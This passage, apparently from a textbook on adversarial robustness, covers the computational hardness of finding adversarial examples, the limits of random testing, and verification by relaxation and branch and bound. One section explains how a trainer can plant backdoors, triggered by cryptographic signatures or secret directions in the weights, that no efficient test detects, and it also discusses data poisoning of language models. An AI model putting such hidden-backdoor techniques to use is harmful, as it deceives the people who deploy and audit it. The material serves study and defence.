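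$$(a \lor b \lor c)\ \land\ (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)\ \land\ (\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot c),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of $a$ becomes $1-a$. Each clause becomes a unit that computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of its three terms}).$$

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and $y = 0$. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y = 1$, however many of the terms are true. For the formula above,

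$$\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c),\\
y_2 &= 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-c-1),\\
y_3 &= 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-1).
\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs $y_1+y_2+y_3$, and the condition is that this sum equals 3. The input (1, 1, 0) gives 2, because it makes the second clause false. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3, so setting $a$ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies the formula.

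However, a network accepts fractions as well. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause unit outputs 1. This happens for any 3-SAT formula, including those that no choice of true and false can satisfy. The proof therefore has to keep the inputs at or near 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add two ReLU units per input to compute

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \eta)$$

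for a small number $\eta$. This equals $\eta$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, falls to zero as $x$ moves inwards by $\eta$, and stays at zero in between. Their published condition, that $g(x)$ lie between 0 and $\eta$, has a slip in it, because every $x$ from 0 to 1 satisfies it. Requiring $g(x) = \eta$ repairs the proof, since only 0 and 1 meet that condition. Requiring $g(x) \geq \eta/2$ would hold $x$ within $\eta/2$ of one of them.

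### The same puzzle as a robustness test

A robustness test has only one output condition, a negative margin, but the construction fits into that too. Let $R_i = 1 - y_i$, which is 1 when clause $i$ is false, and set $\eta = ½$. Then $g(x) = |x-½|$, and $½ - g(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Give a two-class network the margin

$$m(x) = \sum_i R_i(x) + \sum_j \left(½ - |x_j - ½|\right) - ½,$$

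and let the original input have every coordinate at ½. An L-infinity ball of radius ½ then covers every input between 0 and 1, and rescaling the inputs gives any other radius. For the formula above, the margin at a few points is:

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | $R_1, R_2, R_3$ | Total distance from 0 or 1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, ½, 0) | 0, ½, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
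| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

If a formula can be satisfied, both sums are zero at the satisfying input and the margin there is −½. If it can't, the margin is at least ½ everywhere. Rounding each coordinate of any $x$ in the ball to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where at least one clause is false, so that clause's $R_i$ is 1 there. Moving back to $x$ can lower that $R_i$ by no more than the total distance moved, and the second sum equals that distance. The two sums therefore add up to at least 1.

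So this network has an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network of 600 hidden units, but there are $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ ways to set the variables. Restricting the attacker to 8-bit images does not make the problem easier, because the solutions are at corners of the ball, which are among the allowed images.

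This result applies to every efficient attack, including AutoAttack and PGD with a set number of steps and restarts. If an efficient attack reliably found an adversarial example whenever one existed, on every network, it would solve 3-SAT efficiently. So unless all problems in NP have efficient algorithms, possibly randomized ones, every efficient attack misses adversarial examples on some networks. The hidden-corner network defeats PGD, but this argument also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

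### Evidence that there is none

Membership in NP guarantees short evidence only for a "yes", here an adversarial example. For a "no", nobody knows a method of proof that stays short for every network. For the networks built above, such a method would also give short proofs that unsatisfiable formulas have no solution. Most researchers doubt that these always exist, but the question is open. (In the language of complexity theory, it is whether NP equals coNP.)

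Some cases have short proofs. A linear model needs only one formula. A three-variable formula containing all eight clauses that use all three of its variables is unsatisfiable, because each of the eight possible assignments makes exactly one clause false. In other cases, a solver can always produce a valid proof by listing every on/off pattern with a solved linear program for each, but that list can be exponentially long.

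A small experiment in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* shows how this affects running times. For one of the 300-unit aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues asked whether any input within 0.018 of a given input could change a score by at least a set threshold. For one input, the solver found such a change in five seconds at a threshold of 0.01 and in about two hours at 0.02, but needed more than ten hours to prove that there was none at 0.03. For another input, it proved that there was none at each of the three thresholds in 12 to 21 minutes. Proving that no such change exists can therefore be faster than finding one, but a solver that has run for hours without an answer has not shown whether one exists.

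### Settling for an approximate answer

A verifier could prove that there is no adversarial example within some radius $r$ that is smaller than $r_0$, the exact distance to the nearest one. The ratio $r_0/r$ measures how far this guarantee falls short. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than about $\ln n$ for every network with $n$ units. Their theorem is for the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. It describes how the ratio grows with $n$ and sets no limit for a network of a particular size.

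Their proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets, chosen from a given collection, that together contain every element. The network has one input for each set and one unit for each element. That unit is positive only if some set containing the element has its input close to 1, and the output is the lowest value among these units. Starting from all zeros, the smallest L1 change that makes the output positive is almost exactly the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than about $\ln n$ for set cover with $n$ elements. (Building each maximum and minimum from ReLUs takes extra units, which changes the constant in front of the logarithm but not the logarithmic growth.)

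A stronger assumption also rules out somewhat slower algorithms. The exponential time hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weng and colleagues show that, if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{n^c}$, for a certain constant $c$ between 0 and 1, can guarantee the logarithmic ratio.

With two changes, the 3-SAT network rules out much looser guarantees. First, the network clips each input to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs per input, so leaving the original ball creates no new errors. Second, it subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - M)$ from the margin, where $M$ is a very large number. If the formula has a solution, the nearest adversarial example is at most ½ away in L-infinity distance. If not, the nearest is more than $M$ away. Any method that guaranteed a ratio below $2M$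 would distinguish the two cases and so solve 3-SAT, and $M$ can be a million or $2^n$. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee coming within a fixed factor of the true distance on every network.

### Why random sampling is no substitute

Testing a random sample of points from the ball gives a good estimate of the share of the ball on which the model errs, just as polling a thousand people gives a good estimate of the opinions of millions. But robustness requires that share to be exactly zero, and it can be too small to measure by sampling even when an adversarial example is very close to the original input.

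Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how small. Suppose that the nearest error is at distance $r$, beyond a flat decision boundary, and that we draw random points from an L2 ball of radius $R$ around an input with $d$ coordinates. The chance that a point falls on the wrong side of the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

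For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about $6\times10^{-193}$ when the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, $3\times10^{-28}$ when it is five times, and $10^{-7}$ when it is ten times. These values are small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, here 1/55, points towards or away from the boundary. Noise therefore has to be about 55 times as long as the best attack before it commonly moves the image as far towards the boundary.

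The same thing happens in an L-infinity ball. Take a linear model with 3,072 equal weights, where the best attack changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. If we choose each direction at random instead, the chance of doing at least half as much damage is below $e^{-3072/8} \approx 10^{-167}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers.

Sutton's group also tested trained networks. For three small datasets, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They ran a gradient attack on each image and recorded the size of the smallest perturbation that worked. Where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls centered on the image, with radii that were multiples of that size. The last three columns give the share of these images for which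 at least one of the 2,000 caused an error. For the small datasets, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Test images | Gradient attack succeeds | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
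| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Random noise twice as long as a successful attack almost never worked. But at longer distances, errors are much more common than the formula predicts. At ten times the distance, if the boundary were flat, 2,000 random samples would find an error for at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. They actually found one for two images in five. Evidently, either real decision boundaries are not flat over such distances or the gradient attack often missed a closer error. The formula explains why sampling fails, but its exact probabilities don't apply to trained networks.

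Sutton's 2024 lecture slides, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, describe a network that classified a picture of an aeroplane as a cat, with high confidence, after a small, carefully chosen change. When random noise changed the picture's pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network misclassified it in only 4 of 2,000 trials. A tester who drew a hundred random samples would most likely have seen no error.

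Sampling does work when the boundary is extremely close. Sutton and colleagues construct a case where the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and the chance of hitting an error stays above a fixed level. But such a classifier would also misclassify ordinary noisy images, so people would probably notice the problem without a robustness test.

Even in three dimensions, an average over a region can hide a corner where most samples don't fool the network, so high dimension isn't the only difficulty. Dimitrov and colleagues studied regions of rotations, scalings and shears of handwritten digits that an earlier method had judged adversarial by sampling. In the 24 regions they examined, an average of 95.5% of the sampled transformations fooled the network. They then sampled only a small box at the corner closest to the unaltered image, with sides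 a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the regions, fewer than half of these samples fooled the network, and in 9 of those, none did. The box makes up a thousandth of the region's volume, so a thousand samples from the whole region would put about one point in it.

### What worst-case hardness says about trained networks

NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient method fails on some networks, but a network trained to recognize digits may not be one of them. The networks built from logic formulas have weights chosen to encode those formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce similar weights. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with size, so they don't prevent a solver from checking any particular network.

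3-SAT is the standard example of a hard problem, yet modern solvers routinely handle large formulas from engineering. Katz and colleagues make this comparison and report that their solver also does better than the worst case. It could ignore many of the ReLU units in the aircraft networks during the search, which reduced the number of cases by a factor of ten or more.

Approximations also do much better on trained networks than the theorems allow in the worst case. On networks small enough for an exact solver to find the nearest adversarial example, Weng and colleagues proved safe radii within a factor of two to three of the true distance, and did so more than 10,000 times as fast as the solver. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares proven radii with the distances to the nearest adversarial examples that PGD found, for ten MNIST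 images per network. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the proven radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD distances. The true distance lies between the two, so PGD overestimated it by at most a factor of five on these images. For networks trained with a method designed to make such proofs easier, the two differed by a factor of less than 1.5, so the difficulty of checking a network depends partly on how its developers trained it.

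If the proven radius is 0.03 and the nearest known adversarial example is five times farther away, at 0.15, the model's robustness at a budget of 0.1 is still unknown. Settling it may require the full search through on/off patterns.

Worst-case hardness does not protect a model from attackers. It limits an attacker's search as much as a verifier's, but an attacker can succeed on easy cases, and gradient attacks find errors in most undefended networks within a few steps. A worst-case theorem also does not show how to identify networks whose errors are reliably hard to find. That requires the stronger assumptions used in cryptography.

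## Weaknesses that no efficient test can detect

Cryptographers rely on problems that are hard in nearly every instance, not only in the worst case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used such problems to plant a weakness at every input of a model. Only the person who planted the weakness can exploit it. For two simple kinds of network, even someone who reads all the weights cannot tell whether the weakness is there.

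"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company may have built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The company could then sell applicants a small edit to their form, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. Whenever the model's original answer was right, the edited input is an adversarial example.

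### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme uses two matching keys. The secret signing key is used to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone can use the public verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many others. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nearly all cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

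To build the backdoor, split the input into a message $w$, a single bit $v$ and a string $\sigma$ of $n$ bits. If $h$ is the original model, with outputs from −1 to 1, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,v,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^v & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,v),\\ h(w,v,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The key holder picks the answer by choosing $v$, signs $(w,v)$, and writes the signature into the input in place of $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, which in a CIFAR-10 image could be the lowest bits of the colour values. The widely used Ed25519 scheme has 512-bit signatures, so the attack would change at most 513 of the 3,072 values, each by 1/255, compared with the customary budget of 8/255.

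Any input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature, which no efficient search can do. This applies to PGD, AutoAttack and every adaptive attack. Even attacks that read the weights fail, because the weights contain only the public key.

The construction works for any model, but it is hidden only from people who test the model by querying it. Reading the weights reveals that the network checks signatures, which serves no purpose in an ordinary network.

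### Backdoors hidden in the weights

To hide a backdoor from people who read the weights, the trainer has to make the whole network look honest. Honest and dishonest training both use random numbers, so each produces a random model. The two are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm $A$ that tries to tell them apart gives the answer "backdoored" almost equally often for both:

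$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=\text{backdoored}] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=\text{backdoored}]\right| \leq \text{a negligible amount}.$$

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as the security parameter $n$, such as the key length, grows. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if the difference is negligible for algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it is also negligible for algorithms that can read every weight.

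Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network. The network computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are random and training sets only the weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to $k+½$ for some whole number $k$. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns that make no difference:

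$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot (x+s) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big).$$

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model's answer flips unless the sum was very close to zero.

The dishonest trainer's vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$. Distinguishing them from normally distributed vectors is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Earlier work showed that an efficient algorithm for this problem would let a quantum computer efficiently find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot do this efficiently, and they base new encryption standards on related problems. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not expose the backdoor unless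 it also covered those numbers.

The second construction applies to a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The network averages $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i\cdot x)$ over all units and compares the average with a threshold. The dishonest trainer gives the $g_i$ some extra variance $\theta$ along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates, so moving the input along that direction spreads out the values $g_i\cdot x$. For normally distributed values with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the average ReLU output is $\tau/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the larger spread raises the average past the threshold. This backdoor can change a negative answer to a positive one, but not the reverse.

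Detecting the extra variance is the sparse principal component analysis problem. This problem is assumed to be hard because of its link to the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. No efficient method is known for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch for the ReLU backdoor.

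Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker without the secret key can outperform the key holder on the Fourier-feature network, which makes the key matter less. This is probably because a secret vector with $k$ nonzero coordinates has length $2\sqrt{k}$, while a random change of length 1 already shifts each cosine by about a full turn in either direction, which scrambles the terms and will often flip the answer.

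The ReLU network has a similar problem under L2. Stretching an input of length 1 to length $1+\lambda$ multiplies the average by $1+\lambda$. Moving a typical input by $\lambda$ along the secret direction multiplies the average by about $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)}$. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\theta = 1$, the factors are 2.5 and 2.35, so the key raises the average slightly less than stretching does, and its only advantage is that it changes few coordinates. Both constructions hide the key, but neither starts from a network that is robust to L2 changes as large as the key.

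### What follows for verifiers

Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models and has a white-box undetectable backdoor whose changes to the input stay within the ball where those models are robust. Every input to the backdoored model would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient attack could find one, because a success would distinguish the backdoored model from a robust one.

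The same definition limits proofs. Take an efficient, sound verifier that reads the weights, and let $p$ be the probability that it certifies a test input for the honest model. For the backdoored model that probability is zero, because the ball contains an adversarial example and a sound verifier never certifies a false claim. Anyone could therefore use the verifier as a detector, by calling a model honest whenever the verifier certifies the input. The detector's advantage is

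$$p - 0 = p,$$

and undetectability requires this to be negligible. The verifier must almost always refuse to certify the honest model too, so that model could have a true robust accuracy of 100% and a certified accuracy of practically zero. A verifier with unlimited time escapes the argument, since it can search through every case.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that their reasoning about robustness holds for "any conceivable robust learning algorithm". This is true for tests that only query the model, because the signature construction works with every training method. For tests that read the weights, it is true only for training methods that have a white-box undetectable backdoor, and the calculation above shows that some do not. If an efficient sound verifier often certifies the honest models a method produces, then $p$ is large and the verifier detects any backdoor that puts an adversarial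 example in every ball.

For example, the MNIST network from 2017 has a certified accuracy above 94.2%. A version with an adversarial example within the radius used for certification around every input would have a certified accuracy of zero, and a buyer could discover this by running the verifier. Training a network to be easy to verify therefore protects against this kind of backdoor, but not against one that uses larger changes or affects only a few inputs.

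The argument also doesn't show that ordinary training leaves weaknesses of this kind. Someone plants them deliberately, and the honest model may have none.

### Who can plant a backdoor, and in which networks

The two white-box constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer and weights from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) reaches much larger networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two programs of the same size that compute the same function. This method is far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models must also contain scrambled programs.

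More practical versions followed for image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the signature construction and also uses it for watermarking, which lets owners prove that a model is theirs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the sparse secret direction to networks that someone else has already trained, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern convolutional and transformer networks. The distribution of trained weights is unknown, so proving that a backdoored network looks like an honest one requires further assumptions about what honest networks look like.

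Bogdanov and colleagues hide a different weakness in deep networks and make it undetectable in a stronger sense. The first layer of their networks is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ values, and the later layers may neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer picks a random vector $z$ of 1s and −1s and draws a first-layer matrix that maps $z$ almost to zero. Adding $z$ to any input then hardly changes the output. The distributions of honest and backdoored models are nearly the same, differing by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, so even unlimited computing power gives little help in telling them apart.

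It follows that nearly every honestly trained network of this kind also has such a vector, though nobody knows it, and under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find one. Honest training therefore leaves a weakness that efficient tests miss. However, this weakness makes the network treat two different inputs as alike, whereas an adversarial example in an epsilon ball makes it treat two similar inputs as different. A perfectly robust training method could not have a backdoor that gives every model adversarial examples while keeping the distributions of backdoored and honest models nearly the same, because most honest models would then have adversarial examples too.

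The attacker also needs control over the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add training examples labelled according to a secret trigger rule. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The defender must first obtain labelled triggers to recover the rule, so the result doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

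### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might hope to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further. But gradient descent usually leaves a signature check alone, because the check never passes on ordinary data and its weights receive no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise to the input at prediction time instead. For a model with outputs from −1 to 1, the defence replaces $h(x)$ with an average,

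$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\,h(x+t),$$

where $t$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s_0$ in each coordinate. If two inputs are a distance $r$ apart and $r$ is small compared with $s_0$, their noisy copies are spread over almost the same region, so the two averages must be close:

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{r}{s_0} \approx 0.8\,\frac{r}{s_0}.$$

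Goldwasser and colleagues give a constant of about 3.8. Their proof leaves out a cross term, but comparing the two normal distributions directly gives the smaller constant. The bound holds for every model, even one designed maliciously. If the noise is ten times as large as the backdoor's change to the input, the averaged output moves by at most 0.08. About a thousand noisy copies of the input are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

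Noise also reduces accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over their range, the average error rises by at most $2Ls_0\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs. With 3,072 inputs, $s_0 = 1$ and $L = 0.001$, this bound is 0.11. The buyer can measure the actual loss of accuracy on test data.

The defence fails if the backdoor's change is large compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan for this, for example by using an error-correcting code to make the signature survive the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way around the defence, in which the attacker corrupts the model's answers throughout a small region around one chosen input. This barely affects overall accuracy, but the noisy copies of that input all get the same wrong answer, so averaging does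 not correct it.

Their own defence queries the model far from the chosen input $x^*$. It assumes that the true answer is close to a linear function of the input and that the model is accurate on most inputs. The defender draws two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly back to $x^*$. If the points are at distances 1 and 2 from $x^*$ and the answers are 3 and 5, the answer at $x^*$ should be 1. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so it rarely falls in a corrupted region. Taking the median over many repetitions removes the exceptions.

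The number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs. But in high dimensions the two points are usually almost the same distance from $x^*$, so extending the line magnifies any error in the answers by a factor proportional to the number of inputs. The defence also works only if the true answers follow a known, simple form. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, but the labels of photographs have no obvious such form.

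A defender can also wait until a suspicious input arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who must make a model err on one randomly chosen input while changing few of its other answers. The defender sees the model and one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. If the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, the defender can learn a copy from the model's answers on random inputs and check whether the copy and the model agree on the suspicious input. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size.

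## Proving that no adversarial input exists

A verifier is a program that computes a lower bound on a network's margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, it proves that the ball contains no adversarial example. The bound is usually lower than the true worst margin, because the verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation that allows every output the network can produce and some that it can't. A sound verifier may therefore fail to certify a robust input, whereas PGD may miss an adversarial example that exists.

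A negative bound doesn't show whether an adversarial input exists, so a verifier can return a proof that none exists, a counterexample or "unknown". Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample for every network it accepts.

### One margin, bounded three ways

Take a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

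The two ReLU terms add up to the size of $x$, so the true worst margin is 0.5, at either end of the range.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which finds a lower and an upper bound on the output of every unit, layer by layer. Here each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails because this bound is negative. The calculation includes the case where both units output 1, which is impossible because $x$ would have to be both 1 and −1.

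A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. If a unit's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the ReLU curve lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \leq \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This line and the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least $z$ enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the curve. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \leq (1+x)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \leq (1-x)/2$. When we add these bounds, $x$ cancels, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves robustness.

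The third method splits the problem by the sign of $x$. If $x \geq 0$, the second unit is off and the margin is $1.5 - x \geq 0.5$. If $x \leq 0$, the first unit is off and the margin is $1.5 + x \geq 0.5$. Both cases are exact, but each additional unit we split can double the number of cases.

When a unit raises the margin, the proof needs a lower bound on its output. Any line $az$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, so the verifier can choose the slope. For the margin $0.3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$ on the same range, the lower bound is $0.3 - |a - 0.5|$. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.2, and a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0.3.

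The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. This search can get stuck, just as PGD can, but a poor result only weakens the bound. It never produces a false certificate, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

### The hidden corner under a verifier

The ten-input network with a hidden corner withstood practically any number of PGD restarts. Its margin over the cube $[-1,1]^{10}$ was

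$$m(u) = 1 - 0.05\sum_i u_i - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i s_i u_i - 9\Big).$$

In interval arithmetic, both sums are at most 10, so the second term subtracts at most 0.5 and the last at most 4. The lower bound is 1 − 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. Because this is negative, the verifier cannot issue a certificate, even though PGD's failure to find an adversarial input suggested that none existed.

This alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because the interval bound was also negative for the robust one-input model. The linear relaxation tells us more. The input of the last unit ranges from −19 to 1, so the unit's output is at most $(\sum_i s_i u_i + 10)/20$. Substituting this gives

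$$m(u) \geq -1 - 0.05\sum_i u_i - 0.2\sum_i s_i u_i.$$

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of −3 when every $u_i = s_i$, which is the hidden corner. The real network also has a margin of −3 there, so the attempted proof has produced an adversarial example. The same calculation works for the 784-pixel version.

### Where one unit at a time is not enough

The triangle is the best convex description of a single unit, but a set of triangles can still be a poor description of several units together. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and the margin

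$$m(x_1,x_2) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The two units never add up to more than 2, so the true worst margin is 0.5. Each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, which makes the upper lines $(x_1+x_2+2)/2$ and $(x_1-x_2+2)/2$. Their sum is $x_1+2$, which can reach 3, so the bound on the margin is −0.5. At the point (1, 0), the triangles allow each unit to output 1.5, although each really outputs 1, so no choice of lines for the separate units can give a better bound.

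A relaxation loses more precision as its errors pass through more layers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the best single-unit relaxation exactly. This hardly narrowed the gap between the proofs and PGD, so the weakness came from the relaxation itself, not from poorly chosen bounding lines.

One remedy is to add inequalities that involve several units. In the example, adding the inequality that the two outputs sum to at most 2 would be enough to complete the proof. Such inequalities are called cutting planes, and α,β-CROWN generates them automatically. The other remedy is to split the problem into cases.

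### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits only where the relaxation is too weak. In the two-input example, the first bound was −0.5, so the verifier picks a unit, say the one with input $x_1+x_2$, and treats its two states separately:

- If the unit is off, the margin is at least $2.5 - (x_1-x_2+2)/2$, which is never below 0.5. This case is finished.
- If the unit is on, the bound is $2.5 - (x_1+x_2) - (x_1-x_2+2)/2$, which falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). This case needs another split.

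Splitting the second case on the other unit gives the margins $2.5 - 2x_1$ and $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$, both at least 0.5. The proof needed three final cases instead of the four in a full list. With hundreds of undecided units, a positive bound near the top of the tree can remove an enormous number of on/off patterns.

The verifier can use each split to strengthen the bound. In a branch where a unit's input $z(x)$ is at least zero, $m(x) \geq m(x) - \beta z(x)$ for every $\beta \geq 0$. The right-hand side is easier to bound over the whole ball, and the verifier can tune $\beta$ by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes, without making the bound invalid.

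A mixed-integer solver does much the same with general-purpose software. It describes each undecided unit, with input $z$ and output $y$, by a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \geq 0,\quad y \geq z,\quad y \leq u\,b,\quad y \leq z - l\,(1-b).$$

These conditions force $y = z$ if $b = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $b = 0$. If we let $b$ take fractional values, they describe exactly the triangle. The solver starts with that relaxation and fixes the values of $b$ as needed. Narrower limits $l$ and $u$ give smaller triangles, so fast bound propagation usually comes first.

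Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers prove robustness by searching for a counterexample and showing that none can exist. In the Reluplex procedure, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the solver first finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, ignoring the ReLUs. For the one-input example, a counterexample needs two outputs that add up to at least 1.5, and the solver might propose $x = 0$ with both outputs at 0.75. But a ReLU with input 0 must output 0, so the solver adjusts the values and tries again. After it has repaired the same unit a set number of times, originally 20, it splits the problem into two cases at that unit. When $x \geq 0$, the outputs add up to $x$, which cannot reach 1.5, and the other case fails in the same way.

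Wu and colleagues prefer to split on a unit whose input range is balanced around zero, such as −2 to 2. If the range is −0.1 to 3.9, the off case is nearly trivial and the on case is nearly as hard as the original problem. Their parallel solver gives each subproblem a time limit. If the limit expires, the solver splits the subproblem and gives each part more time. When it splits into four each time and the problem has no counterexample, fewer than a quarter of its calls time out.

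### Training a network to be verifiable

Adversarial training uses the loss at the point PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. Certified training uses an upper bound, usually the loss computed from interval bounds. Reducing this upper bound limits how large the true worst loss can be, so training cannot succeed merely by making errors harder for the attack to find.

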